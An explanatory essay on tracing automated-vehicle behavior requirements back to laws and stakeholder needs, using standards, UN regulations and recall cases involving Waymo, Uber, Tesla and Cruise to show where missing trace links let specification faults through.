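# Tracing the specified behavior of autonomous systems back to stakeholder needs

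## Needs, requirements, maneuvers and the links between them

Requirements traceability is the ability to link a requirement back to its sources, such as stakeholders' reasons, hazards and regulatory codes, and forward to designs, code and test cases (Guo, Steghöfer and colleagues, 2024, *Natural Language Processing for Requirements Traceability*). The requirements at issue here concern the behavior of automated cars, aircraft, ships and robots, such as when they must stop, give way, slow down or turn back. For a driverless car's requirement to stop at a pedestrian crossing, complete records would lead back to the traffic law behind it, and forward to the software that implements it and the tests that check it.

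Most of the worked examples come from road traffic. An automated driving system performs the whole driving task without a human driver in control, within conditions its developers have set. Such systems are level 3 and above on SAE International's scale of driving automation. In June 2026 a United Nations forum approved the first global regulations for fully autonomous driving (UN News, *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles*, 2026).

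### Who needs what

A stakeholder is anyone who is affected by the system or accountable for it. The stakeholders of a driverless taxi include its passengers, who want to arrive in reasonable time, and the pedestrians, cyclists and other drivers who share the road with it without having agreed to. Regulators approve the vehicle, an operator runs the fleet, and insurers pay when something goes wrong and want to know why it did. Police, fire and ambulance crews need the taxi to keep out of their way. *What's Really Different with AI?* (Nolte, Salem et al., 2025) points out that harm, defined more broadly than physical injury, can include flawed interactions with emergency responders.

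A stakeholder need is something a stakeholder expects of the system. Needs are often vague, and they can conflict. *An Ontology-based Approach Toward Traceable Behavior Specifications in Automated Driving* (Salem, Nolte and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a pedestrian crossing, where passengers may expect the car to stop only if a collision is imminent, while pedestrians may expect it to slow down early out of respect for their right of way. The paper uses the term "knowledge source" for a document in which developers find needs, such as a traffic code, a court ruling or an ethics guideline. Needs also include limits. NASA's guidance on stakeholder expectations lists money, delivery time and geopolitical goals among the limits that stakeholders may set.

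A stakeholder requirement is a need rewritten so that it is clear, consistent with the other requirements and checkable. *Stakeholder Needs Definition*, an article in the online systems engineering reference SEBoK, gives the example of wanting to maneuver a car easily into a parking space. This need becomes several statements: make the car easier to drive, reduce the effort of handling it, assist the driver, and protect the bodywork against shocks and scratches. The next refinement, to system requirements, adds measurable criteria. A single need may produce several requirements at this stage too, according to SEBoK's *System Requirements Definition*. Engineers can add a lot in this process. In the parking example, someone inferred the need for scratch protection from a wish for easy parking, and unless that person wrote the inference down, a later reader cannot tell it from something the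 customer demanded.

### One chain, from a need to a test

One example of a need is "pedestrians should be able to cross". Section 26 of the German road traffic regulation (StVO) turns part of this need into law. A driver must give way to pedestrians who foreseeably intend to use a marked crossing, and must let them cross. Salem and colleagues derive a driving maneuver from section 26.

The law is still too vague to implement, so they first define its terms. A valid crossing needs painted lines (sign 293 in the German catalog), and a blue sign (sign 350) indicates it. "Foreseeably intends" is harder to define, so for their example they assume that a pedestrian standing near the crossing intends to use it. The requirement is then roughly that when the car approaches a valid crossing and a pedestrian is near it, the car shall stop before the crossing.

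The stop is a maneuver, an abstract class of movements with one intention. Salem and colleagues use a small set of maneuvers: start, stop, follow the desired speed or follow a vehicle ahead for movement along the road, and keep lane, change lane or pass for movement across it. The car must combine "keep lane" with "stop" at the crossing. The requirement at this level doesn't specify how hard to brake or which sensors to use to find the pedestrian, so that it still applies if the hardware changes.

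The next steps are ordinary engineering. A team might assign the requirement to two software functions, one that detects pedestrians near a crossing and one that plans the stop. It would then write a simulation test in which a car approaches a marked crossing where a pedestrian is waiting at the kerb. The test passes if the car stops before the lines and stays there until the pedestrian has crossed.

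A scenario is a sequence of scenes that shows how a traffic or mission situation unfolds, such as the approach, the wait and the crossing. The operational design domain is the set of conditions for which developers designed the system, such as inner-city roads with one lane in each direction. A behavior specification is a consistent set of requirements stating which maneuvers the vehicle may perform under which conditions. Salem and colleagues distinguish norm behavior from target behavior. Norm behavior, such as that expressed in Section 26, is what law, society or ethics expects across all scenarios, and it may still contain contradictions. Developers choose the target behavior for one scenario, such as stopping for this pedestrian at this crossing, after interpreting the norms and resolving the conflicts.

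### What a trace link holds

A trace link is a recorded connection between two items in such a chain. The standard reference chapter, *Traceability Fundamentals* by Gotel, Cleland-Huang and colleagues, defines the basic terms, including traces, trace artifacts (the items at either end) and links. However, *Cutting through the Jungle* by Holtmann, Steghöfer and colleagues (2020) found that definitions partly contradict each other even among requirements engineers, and that researchers who work with system models use the same words in other senses.

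At a minimum a link names its two ends. That is enough to draw a diagram and too little to defend a decision. Someone who learns that the stopping requirement comes from section 26 still does not know why standing near a crossing counts as intending to cross. A fuller record for that link might look like this, with the legal content from Salem and colleagues' analysis and the last two rows added for illustration:

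| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Source | Section 26 StVO and its administrative guideline |
| Target | Requirement to stop before a valid crossing when a pedestrian is near it |
| Type of relation | The target derives from the source |
| Reason | The section obliges drivers to give way and let the pedestrian cross |
| Assumptions | The road lies in a built-up area, where German law allows such crossings; a pedestrian near the crossing intends to use it |
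| Owner | The engineer and the lawyer who agreed on this reading |
| Date | Day of the decision, and the version of the regulation they used |

*Integrating High-Level Requirements to Low-Level Tests with Machine-Readable V&V Specifications* (Arief, Khatim and colleagues, 2026) presents VNVSPEC, an open-source framework in which each link has a type, such as "derives from", "verifies" or "maps to standard". The rationale is stored with the requirement rather than in the link, and the date is stored with the test evidence, next to a verdict of pass, fail or inconclusive. The program rejects circular links, so no requirement can justify itself. It can also generate "verifies" links by scanning a project's files for requirement identifiers, but people still have to write the links from a user's requirement to the technical ones by hand.

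The assumptions field is the easiest to leave empty and probably matters most for safety. Suppose developers assumed that people standing beside a crossing intend to cross, but a fleet's recordings show that many people beside a certain crossing are waiting for a bus. If the assumption was recorded, developers can find and revise every requirement that depends on it. Otherwise, they know only that the car stops for no apparent reason and that a statute seems to require it to.

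### Directions of tracing, and where the trouble sits

Forward tracing starts from a need and follows the links to requirements, code and tests. If the links stop before they reach code and tests, either nobody has met the need or nobody has recorded meeting it. Backward tracing starts from a test, a function or a maneuver and follows the links back to the need it serves. A requirement with no source may rest on something an engineer knew but never wrote down, or it may no longer serve a purpose.

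The requirements specification, the agreed collection of requirements, divides the chain in two. Pre-specification tracing covers what happened before a requirement entered the specification, such as an interview, a legal opinion or a meeting where two departments compromised. Post-specification tracing covers what developers then built from the requirement. The two parts need different work because code and tests carry identifiers that a program can match, while a compromise may survive only in someone's minutes or memory. Engineers can trace forward or backward in either part, and an engineer who asks why the car stops at a crossing has to trace backward through both.

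Gotel and Finkelstein introduced this division in *An Analysis of the Requirements Traceability Problem* (1994). Drawing on empirical studies with more than 100 practitioners and a review of the support then available, they reported that most problems attributed to poor traceability came from inadequate tracing before the specification. The division also led them to doubt that any single solution would cover the whole problem. Their evidence is more than thirty years old and concerns problems in development projects rather than accidents, so it cannot establish how often a missing early link makes an automated vehicle unsafe.

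*The Benefits of Pre-Requirements Specification Traceability* (Krause, Kaufmann et al., 2022) gives some idea of why that part stays weak. It draws on a review of 67 publications and interviews with ten practitioners at five companies, one of them in the automotive industry. Early links let people find out why a requirement exists, why it changed and who was involved. Seven of the ten interviewees mentioned going back to a requirement's origin to get context, clear up an ambiguity or judge its importance. Consultants were more aware of such uses than people working inside projects, which Krause and colleagues suggest is probably because companies tend to call consultants in once something has gone wrong. Ten interviews are too few to show how common any of this is, but the pattern fits a familiar incentive problem, in which the person who would have to record a link seldom needs it later.

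Guo and colleagues note that even in regulated industries, teams often create links ad hoc, possibly as an afterthought for certification, and end up with links that are incomplete, wrong, redundant or conflicting. This delay is especially harmful for early links. An engineer can match a finished maneuver to a plausible statute at any time, but the assumptions that led from the statute to the maneuver may be lost by then.

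### What changes when nobody is driving

The maker of a conventional car specifies how the brakes respond to the pedal, and the driver decides when to press it. Even with driver assistance, developers mainly have to assure safe interaction between the system and the driver. As Salem and colleagues describe the shift, developers of an automated vehicle have to assure safe behavior toward the surrounding traffic, including everything the driver used to decide.

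Traffic law can use undefined terms such as "foreseeable intention" and "moderate speed" because drivers can interpret them in each situation. Salem and colleagues observe that such terms keep the legal system flexible but create some uncertainty. A driver can see, for instance, whether a pedestrian at the kerb is an adult or a child. It may be reasonable to assume that an adult away from the marked crossing will let the car pass, but a child might walk out there, believing they have right of way. While a driver makes this judgment only for the situation at hand, a developer has to make it in advance and in writing for every vehicle in the fleet.

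This makes Gotel and Finkelstein's result more pressing than it was for the software of 1994. Developers now have to specify much that used to be custom, and custom often has no written rule to cite. Where a statute exists, the link can point to it. For a local habit, such as how long to hesitate before edging into a junction, the developer's recorded reasoning may be the only source.

### When every part works and the car is still wrong

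Another international standard, ISO 21448, deals with hazards that arise without a fault in the vehicle, such as a failed sensor or a processor that returns wrong data. Its subject is the "safety of the intended functionality" (SOTIF). One of the causes it covers is the specification insufficiency, a gap or error in what the developers specified. The standard requires traceability of specification and design. Salem and colleagues point out that it also calls for developers to find such insufficiencies in the intended behavior, but does not explain how to specify behavior in the first place.

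In a hypothetical example from Nolte and colleagues, an automated car is following its lane past a row of parked vehicles when a pedestrian is about to step into the road from between two of them. The car's sensors and software are working properly, but it is going too fast to brake in time. The developers had included pedestrians and parked vehicles in the operational design domain, but they had not specified that parked vehicles create hidden areas where a person might be.

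Tests written from that specification would pass because it doesn't mention hidden areas. To find the gap, someone has to compare the specification with the street or with the need behind it, which is that the car must not hit people. Developers then carry the correction down the chain, adding hidden areas to the car's model of its surroundings and requiring the car to be able to respond to pedestrians it cannot yet see. If the car uses a learned model for perception, they also require training data with hidden areas labeled. This hypothetical case illustrates how an insufficiency works, but it doesn't show how often insufficiencies occur. Nolte and colleagues also state that no analysis will find every insufficiency, because developers cannot foresee every situation a vehicle will meet. They conclude that developers have to keep monitoring vehicles in the field and reopen earlier decisions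 when the evidence contradicts them.

Developers still have to persuade a regulator, and themselves, that what remains is acceptable. Nolte and colleagues quote an international standard that defines assurance as "grounds for justified confidence" that a claim has been or will be satisfied. An assurance case presents those grounds as a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is acceptably safe. Vehicle regulation calls this a safety case, and the UN rules of June 2026 are built around one (Connected Automated Driving, *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles*, 2026). Suppose a manufacturer claims that its car gives way at crossings and offers ten thousand passed simulations as evidence. The simulations support the claim only if their pass criterion matches the requirement and the requirement matches a defensible reading of the law. If the link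 to section 26 is missing, the simulations show that the car does what its developers specified, but not whether that specification meets the law.

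## What incidents and experiments show about missing links

Companies seldom publish the requirements behind their vehicles' behavior, so outsiders can rarely see how a specification failed. Recalls are an exception, because US rules require the manufacturer to describe the defect. One of the most informative recalls involves Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, whose cars repeatedly drove past stopped school buses starting in September 2025. Waymo traced the problem to two kinds of intended behavior that conflicted.

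### Two requirements for one school bus

Section 545.066 of the Texas Transportation Code requires drivers who approach a school bus showing its stop signals to stop and remain stopped. Other states have similar laws. The laws are needed because children getting on or off may cross the road, possibly without looking.

Waymo had also designed its software to keep out of the way of "priority vehicles", which included public buses and school buses. This requirement plausibly serves a need too, since a driverless car that blocks a bus delays everyone on board. Waymo described how it conflicted with the requirement to stop for school buses in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which it filed with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US regulator of vehicle safety. A car that had stopped for a school bus, or was about to, could calculate that it was obstructing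 the bus or another priority vehicle. It would then drive on to clear the way while the bus still had its lights flashing or its stop arm out.

The priority-vehicle feature was older than the fault. According to Waymo, the fault appeared only with the software release of August 20, 2025, which changed how the software predicts what other road users intend to do. After the change, the software sometimes concluded that a car waiting for a school bus was in the bus's way. The violations therefore came from a change to a component that served both requirements, and Waymo did not report changing either one.

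| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| August 20, 2025 | Waymo releases the software with the new prediction method; broad deployment follows in mid-September |
| September 22 | A car slows to 5 mph for a school bus and then drives on, the first event Waymo later attributes to the conflict |
| September 25 to November 14 | Waymo's cars incur 12 citations that the company attributes to the conflict |
| October | Waymo's engineers look into a rise in passed school buses, find the cause and write a correction |
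| October 17 | NHTSA opens an investigation |
| October 30 | Waymo's Field Safety Committee decides to send out the correction ahead of the normal release schedule |
| November 5 to 17 | The correction reaches all affected vehicles |
| December 2 | Waymo's Safety Board decides on a recall |
| December 10 | Waymo files the recall, which covers 3,067 vehicles |

Waymo reported no collisions related to the behavior. It had updated every car before it filed the recall, so no cars had to be brought in.

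NHTSA's investigation began with a media report from Atlanta about an incident also on September 22. NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) describes how the car came out of a side street toward the right side of a bus with its lights flashing and stop arm extended. The car stopped, then drove around the front of the bus, near students getting off, and continued down the road along the bus's left side. NHTSA noted that Waymo's system had passed 100 million miles in July 2025 and was adding about two million a week, and it considered earlier incidents of the same kind highly likely.

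Those 100 million miles were driven before the August release, so if Waymo's account is right, they could not have revealed the fault. In *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, the safety researcher Phil Koopman argued that new failures of this kind would undermine safety claims based on mileage, because the earlier miles were driven with different software. He also asked how such failures could have passed validation. Waymo reported validating the correction before sending it out, but its recall report does not describe how it validated the August release.

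### Whether links would have exposed the conflict

Suppose Waymo had linked each requirement to its source. The requirement to stay stopped would trace back to section 545.066 and its counterparts in other states. The requirement to make way for buses might trace back to a complaint from a transit agency, or to an engineer's idea of courteous driving. Anyone who listed all the requirements that mention school buses would have seen these two together, noticed that only the first was based on a statute, and almost certainly asked which should take priority.

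This is inference, and Waymo's engineers may have had such a list and seen no conflict in practice, since by the company's account the older predictions never produced one. In that case, it would have been more useful to link both requirements to the prediction software and record the assumption that the software can tell a car waiting for a bus from one blocking it. Whoever changed the prediction method would then have had a recorded reason to repeat the school bus tests. Engineers call this use of links impact analysis, and it works only if someone checks the links before release.

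The update supplied the missing order of precedence, so the software no longer prioritizes getting out of another vehicle's way over staying stopped for a school bus with its signals on. Methods exist for ranking conflicting rules, but developers can apply them only to conflicts they have noticed.

A second recall suggests that this kind of fault was not confined to school buses. In June 2026 Waymo decided to recall vehicles over their behavior at freeway construction zones. The recall report (NHTSA, 2026) attributes an event at one such zone to the software "inappropriately prioritizing the avoidance of other freeway hazards", to a failure to recognize the construction zone, or to both. If the priorities were at fault, two sensible safety requirements had again conflicted without being ranked correctly. A link between requirements would not have helped the software recognize the zone.

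### A regulator asks for the links afterwards

On December 3, 2025, a week before Waymo filed the school bus recall, the regulator, NHTSA, sent the company a long list of questions, *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025). In several of them, NHTSA asked for the contents of trace links. It wanted the criteria that the car, or a person assisting it remotely, uses to decide that the car may pass a stopped school bus. It asked whether Waymo believed its approach complied with each applicable traffic law, and on what basis. If the approach differed between places, Waymo had to give all the reasons. The company also had to list every relevant design change since March 4, 2020, with its date, its reason, and the software versions before and after.

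A company that had kept complete links could answer much of this from its records instead of having to reconstruct the reasons from whatever its staff had kept. NHTSA's definition of a document covers emails, minutes, notes and appointment books. Failing to answer promptly and fully could cost up to $27,874 per violation per day. The letter shows that a regulator can demand the chain from law to behavior after an incident, whether or not the developer built one beforehand. It does not show that having one would have prevented the incident.

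Waymo declined the Austin school district's request to suspend service around schools at pick-up and drop-off times. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* reported that the company believed its updated cars did better than human drivers around school buses. Koopman's rough calculation put Waymo's record at perhaps ten times worse than that of human drivers. Any such comparison depends on how often the cars meet stopped school buses, a number that NHTSA requested in its December letter. The comparison also doesn't show whether the specification is correct, because a fleet could illegally pass fewer buses than human drivers do and still have a requirement that sends its cars past a bus when the law requires them to wait.

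### The wrong answer on January 12

On January 12, 2026, after the correction had been installed across the affected fleet, an empty Waymo car stopped for a school bus on East Oltorf Street in Austin. The bus was loading students on the other side of the road, with its red lights flashing and two stop arms out. A preliminary account, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), was published by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transportation accidents and issues recommendations but does not regulate.

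The car was the first vehicle to stop. It sent a question to Waymo's remote assistance staff: "is this a school bus with active signals?" An agent in Novi, Michigan, answered "No", and the car passed the bus while the stop arms were still extended. Four human drivers had passed the bus while the Waymo car waited, and another followed it, making six vehicles in all, but nobody crashed.

The question contained the right legal condition, since the duty to stay stopped depends on whether the bus is showing its signals. Based on the preliminary facts, the car would have driven on even with a complete and correct link from that question to section 545.066. The error was one person's wrong answer about what was in front of the car, which a trace link cannot correct.

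Links could still have helped with the design around the answer. When a remote assistant can release a car from a legal duty, the assistant's decision is part of how the system meets that duty. A complete chain would therefore lead from the statute to the wording of the prompt, the assistant's training and the rule for acting on a "No". Someone following that chain might have asked whether a single answer should be enough to move a car that has already stopped for a bus. About six weeks earlier, NHTSA had asked for a detailed description of remote assistance's role around school buses. The NTSB has not yet determined a probable cause and is also looking into other Austin incidents, including one two days later that involved a bus on a special-needs route.

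### After the fix

Before January, the Austin district had already recorded 19 illegal passes in the 2025–26 school year, according to a letter quoted by The Robot Report. In one of them, a student who had just crossed in front of the car was still in the road. The letter also said that five of the incidents happened after Waymo told the district about updates meant to solve the problem, and Axios reported that those five were in November. The rollout lasted until November 17, so some of the cars involved may still have been running the old software, and the count alone does not show that the updates failed.

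A year later, on November 6, 2026, NHTSA closed its first investigation and opened a recall query (RQ26006) into 2,895 Waymo vehicles to examine whether the remedy had worked. The regulator's filing, as summarized in Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026), refers to "a large number of reported incidents" and dates most of those it identified to after November 17, 2025. The total is confidential. The query will also look for the causes of the later incidents, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026), a Reuters report.

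Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements around school buses and had "received no citations since March". The company also said it would answer NHTSA's questions and welcomed further discussion of how recall procedures should apply to driving software that changes over time (St-Pierre, 2026, *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions*).

Neither side's figure shows whether the correction worked. The faulty release was in wide use for only about two months before the correction was complete, but almost a year had passed since then when NHTSA opened the query. Most incidents could therefore fall after the correction even if the rate had dropped sharply. Citation counts are also a poor measure of behavior because they depend on how closely the cars are monitored. Koopman points out that most of the reports came from Austin because its buses carry enforcement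 cameras, whereas Atlanta relied on witnesses. The months since March also include the summer holidays, when few school buses run.

The January incident shows how a recall can remove one cause and leave the requirement unmet. Waymo's correction addressed cars that moved off to avoid obstructing a bus, but Section 545.066 applies whatever the reason for moving off, including a mistaken answer from remote assistance in Michigan. Tests derived from the defect could therefore all pass while cars kept driving past buses for other reasons. Deriving them from the statute would mean checking whether the car stays put through the whole stop, including when it uses remote assistance.

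*Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, November 30, 2026) reported that Waymo had recalled 4,488 vehicles, apparently its whole fleet, for two reasons. The cars had entered closed freeway lanes, and they had failed to stay stopped when police signaled to them by hand. Waymo counted eleven closed-lane incidents between October 1 and November 9, none with a collision or injury, and has taken its cars off freeways for now. As in the school bus case, a car signaled by police has to stay stopped until someone else releases it. This similarity does not establish a common cause, but it would be a reason to look for one duty, "stay stopped until released", behind several separately written requirements.

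### A need nobody specified: Uber in Tempe

On March 18, 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg in Tempe, Arizona, as she walked a bicycle across a road at night, away from any crosswalk. The NTSB's report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), found that the car's sensors had detected her 5.6 seconds before impact. The software classified her at different moments as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object, but never as a pedestrian. The software's design did not account for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk.

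Arizona law requires pedestrians to yield when they cross outside a crosswalk, but every driver must still take due care to avoid hitting a pedestrian on any roadway. In this reconstruction, if Uber's developers had recorded the due-care rule as a source and traced it forward, they would have found requirements for pedestrians at crosswalks but none for pedestrians elsewhere.

The reconstruction depends on someone entering the due-care rule, because forward tracing does little to reveal a need that developers never collected. A team that had listed only the crosswalk rules could have linked each one to code and tests and found nothing missing. Similarly, in the German example of section 26, a developer could fully trace the duty to stop at marked crossings and still overlook a child who steps out thirty meters further on.

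The missing requirement was one of several failures behind the crash, and traceability links would have left others in place. Each time the software reclassified Herzberg, it ignored her earlier positions when predicting her path. Uber had also programmed a one-second delay before emergency action to reduce false alarms. The NTSB found that the probable cause was the safety operator's failure to watch the road while looking at a phone, and it listed Uber's inadequate assessment of safety risks among the contributing factors.

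### A maneuver specified against the law: Tesla's rolling stops

Tesla's January 2022 recall (number 22V-037) concerned a feature its developers had built deliberately. The feature, part of the Full Self-Driving beta software, let a car roll through an all-way-stop intersection at up to 5.6 mph without stopping completely. Tesla designed it to operate only when the software detected no relevant moving cars, pedestrians or cyclists nearby, visibility was sufficient, and every road entering the intersection had a speed limit of 30 mph or less. The feature had been available since October 2020. After two meetings with NHTSA, Tesla disabled it through a software update covering 53,822 vehicles. Tesla knew of no crashes or injuries linked to the feature.

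The software required a human driver to supervise it, so it was not an automated driving system in the sense used here. But it behaved as specified, and the fault lay entirely in the specification.

Of the cases here, the rolling stop is the one where a link to the law would have shown the fault most directly. State traffic codes require a complete stop at a stop sign, so anyone who tried to link the feature to one of those codes would have found the conflict. A more accurate link would have cited custom, since many people drive this way and drivers behind them may expect it. That is a real stakeholder expectation, though it conflicts with a statute.

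Still, developers who wrote such careful conditions very likely knew what a stop sign means. If so, they would have learned nothing new from a link. It would have been useful because someone would have had to write down why custom should override the law and who made that decision. The recall documents offer little evidence about the company's management, so whether this would have stopped the feature is a guess.

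### A condition left out: Cruise's pull-over

On October 2, 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian, throwing her into the path of a driverless car operated by Cruise, then a subsidiary of General Motors. The Cruise car braked, struck her and stopped. It then tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet.

Pulling over after a crash usually makes sense because a car stopped in a traffic lane may cause a second collision. Cruise designed its cars to choose between stopping in place and pulling over based on the severity and location of the impact. In its recall of 950 vehicles that November (number 23E-086), the company reported that its collision detection software could respond wrongly after a crash, for example when a pedestrian was low on the ground in the car's path. On October 2, the software misclassified the impact as a side impact, so the car pulled over.

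A good link for this maneuver would record the reason, "avoid a second collision", and the assumption that moving the car harms nobody. With the assumption written down, a reviewer could easily ask whether anyone might be under or beside the vehicle. A reviewer who traced the maneuver back to the need it served, protecting people after a crash, might also have noticed that this need applies to the person just hit as much as to the traffic behind.

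However, developers can record only the assumptions they think of, and those most likely to overlook a trapped pedestrian are also the most likely to leave the assumptions field empty. Even a recorded condition might not have worked that night. If the specification had said "do not move when a person may be under the car", the software would still have had to detect the person, and it had already misjudged the collision. The fault was partly in the specification and partly in perception, and a trace link can help only with the specification.

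All four cases look easier in hindsight than they were. A reader who knows about the school bus can pick out the two relevant requirements from a specification that may contain thousands, but a reviewer in August 2025 would have had to search them all without knowing that anything was wrong. The sample is also biased because a conflict that an engineer finds through a link and corrects never reaches NHTSA. The cases can show how faults enter a specification, but not what share of those faults links would prevent.

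### Experiments with software developers

Controlled studies avoid the hindsight problem but are further removed from vehicles. In *Do Developers Benefit from Requirements Traceability When Evolving and Maintaining a Software System?* (2015), Patrick Mäder and Alexander Egyed gave 71 participants real maintenance tasks from two existing software projects. The participants had links between requirements and code for only half of the tasks. They sketched their solutions on paper so that the results would depend more on working out what to change than on programming skill.

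With links, participants finished a task about 24% faster on average and produced about 50% more correct solutions, so if a group without links solved four tasks correctly, a similar group with links would solve about six. This is encouraging because people who work faster often make more mistakes. The researchers controlled which tasks came with links, so the difference is unlikely to reflect better engineers choosing to use them.

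However, the participants were given ready-made links. In a company, someone has to spend time creating the links, and some may be missing or wrong. The tasks also started from a known change request, whereas the hard part in the Waymo case was realizing that a change to the prediction method had anything to do with school buses. Links to code would help an engineer who already suspected this find the affected parts, and the experiment suggests they could help substantially, but it did not test whether links lead people to suspect such a connection.

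In *Preventing Defects* (2017), Rempel and Mäder compared the completeness of links with the defect rate in 24 medium to large open-source projects. They measured completeness for four development activities that use the links, and used a statistical model for counts that allowed for differences between projects. For three of the four activities, more complete links went with significantly fewer defects.

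This evidence comes from real projects over long periods, which a short experiment cannot provide, but it is observational. Developers who keep their links in order may also test more thoroughly and review each other's work more carefully, and any of these habits could lower the defect rate. Adjusting for the factors the researchers measured cannot rule out that careful people produce both good links and good code, so the benefit of the links themselves may be smaller than the association implies.

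For autonomous systems, the more serious difficulty is deciding what counts as a defect. In an open-source project, a defect is generally something a user or developer has reported as wrong. Tesla's rolling stop worked as designed for fifteen months, so a count of departures from the specification would not have included it. Such a count would also have excluded the omission of pedestrians from Uber's design, as long as nobody compared the design with actual street conditions. A study of this type can show that links help developers build what was asked for, yet miss cases where the request itself was wrong.

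Both studies therefore apply mainly to the later part of the chain, from requirements to code. The road failures arose largely earlier, in the step from laws and needs to requirements, which is also where Gotel and Finkelstein located most traceability problems in 1994. In a closer test, researchers would give engineers a vehicle's behavior specification containing planted faults, such as two requirements that conflict only when a school bus is present, or a maneuver that breaks a traffic law. They would also give half the engineers the links to statutes and recorded assumptions. They would then count how many faults each group found before any car drove, and how many hours it took to write the links.

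## What safety standards and vehicle regulations require to be traced

The rules that govern development tend to be more exact about the step from requirements to code and tests than about the earlier step from laws and stakeholder needs to requirements, where most of the road failures arose. Some are voluntary standards, which companies follow because customers, insurers or courts expect them to. Others are regulations, which a vehicle must meet to be sold or stay on the road.

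### Standards for road vehicles

ISO 26262 (second edition, 2018) covers harm from electrical and electronic systems that malfunction. Developers start from a hazard, such as a car braking hard on a motorway for no reason. They rate the hazard by how badly people could be hurt, how often the car is in a situation where the fault would matter, and how well people could control the outcome. They then write a safety goal, in this case that the car must not brake hard unintentionally, and refine it into requirements for the system and then for its hardware and software.

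Part 8 of the standard requires each safety requirement to be linked to its source at the next level up, to the requirements that follow from it or the design that implements it, and to the specification for verifying it. People who did not do the work must review it, and they must be more independent as the hazard's rating rises. At the highest rating, they must come from outside the responsible department, though they may work for the same company.

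The upward links end at the hazard. Engineers must list the applicable legal requirements when they first describe the system, but they only have to trace safety requirements, which exist to prevent malfunctions. This process would not have detected Tesla's rolling stops, because the software did what its developers intended.

ISO 21448, published in 2022, covers hazards that arise without a malfunction. Clause 5.3 requires developers to trace the specification and design. The standard leaves open how to specify behavior but is more definite about the steps that follow. Developers look for triggering conditions, such as low sun or a pedestrian hidden by a parked van, that can turn an insufficiency into dangerous behavior. They change the function where they can, then compare the remaining risk with acceptance criteria that they have to justify themselves. A complete record would therefore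 connect a triggering condition to the behavior it causes, the change that deals with it and the evidence that the change works. The developer still decides whether the car should perform the maneuver at all.

UL 4600, an American standard whose third edition came out in 2023, requires developers to write a safety case that connects each claim to evidence through an argument, and to have it independently assessed. It sets no minimum performance and prescribes no particular test. It lists many topics to address, and a developer who leaves out one that the standard treats as important has to give a reason. These lists can help a team find needs it overlooked, because they may include people or situations missing from its own analysis, but they don't specify how the car should behave toward those people or in those situations.

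ISO/TS 5083, a technical specification from 2025, gives guidance on achieving and demonstrating the safety of automated driving at levels 3 and 4. BSI's *Road vehicles safety for automated driving systems design verification and validation* describes an approach that starts from top-level safety objectives and principles in existing publications, then continues through design and testing to the period after deployment. The specification exempts systems that were in operation or under development before its publication, which would include the robotaxis already carrying passengers in 2025. *Approaching Safety-Argumentation-by-Design*, also from 2025, addresses the structure that such guidance leaves open by proposing a life cycle that builds the safety argument around the vehicle's requirements.

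### Assumptions about everyone else

A requirement to keep a safe distance depends on an assumption about what the vehicle ahead might do. IEEE 2846, a standard from 2022, requires developers to state such assumptions. For a set of common scenarios, it lists the assumptions about other road users that a safety model must at least include, such as how hard a vehicle ahead may brake or how long another driver takes to respond, but it lets the developer choose the values.

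The values chosen can greatly change the required gap. Suppose two cars are traveling at 20 meters per second (72 km/h), and the rear car takes half a second to respond before braking at 6 m/s². It covers 10 meters while responding and 20²/(2 × 6), or about 33 meters, while braking. If developers assume that the car ahead can brake no harder than 6 m/s², that car also needs about 33 meters to stop, so a gap of 10 meters is enough. If they assume 8 m/s², the car ahead can stop within 25 meters, so the gap has to be about 18 meters. A reviewer who finds only "keep at least 10 meters" in the specification cannot tell that the distance depends on an assumption about how hard the car ahead can brake.

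The working group behind the standard has since extended it. According to a status report by IEEE (2026), an amendment from May 2026, IEEE 2846a, covers additional scenarios and road users. The report also describes IEEE 3321, a recommended practice from April 2025 that explains step by step how to apply the original standard. The group's eight voting members are all companies, including Waymo, Zoox, Nvidia and Uber. Regulators attend occasionally as observers, and the pedestrians and cyclists whose behavior the group describes have no vote. The companies know a lot about how people behave around automated cars, but they also benefit from milder assumptions, which let a car drive faster and closer to other road users.

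### The United Nations rules of June 2026

The rules that the UN vehicle forum approved in June 2026 come in two versions with the same technical requirements, because countries regulate vehicles under two different treaties. The version under the 1998 Agreement is Global Technical Regulation No. 26. Twelve parties, including the United States, China, Japan and the European Union, voted for it on June 24, and three abstained, according to the session reports in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), an entry in an online register of vehicle regulations. The regulation does not bind manufacturers directly. NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026) explains that each signatory is expected to start adopting all or part of it into national law, and that a country that cannot do so explains why to the forum in writing.

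The version under the 1958 Agreement, a treaty under which an authority approves a type of vehicle before it goes on sale and other member countries recognize the approval, is UN Regulation No. 185. As of early December 2026, the regulation is still formally a draft. Member countries have six months to object from the date of a treaty notice issued on July 30 (United Nations, 2026). Unless more than a fifth of them object, the regulation will count as adopted and enter into force on the same day, around the end of January 2027. UN News reported in June that the process would take roughly one month.

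Both versions require an audited safety management system, which is the set of processes a manufacturer uses to keep its product safe throughout its life. They also require a safety case, credible testing, and monitoring and reporting once the vehicles are in service. Japan's representative told the forum in March 2026 that the drafts rely more on these than on strict test methods and pass/fail criteria, as recorded in GlobalAutoRegs' *Draft Guidance and Interpretation Document for the ADS Regulations* (2026). *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a commentary on the January draft by the law firm Sidley, also notes that the draft sets no single performance threshold. Because there are few fixed tests, approval depends heavily on whether a manufacturer's evidence supports its claims, so the links between evidence and claims matter more than they do for a headlamp or a tire.

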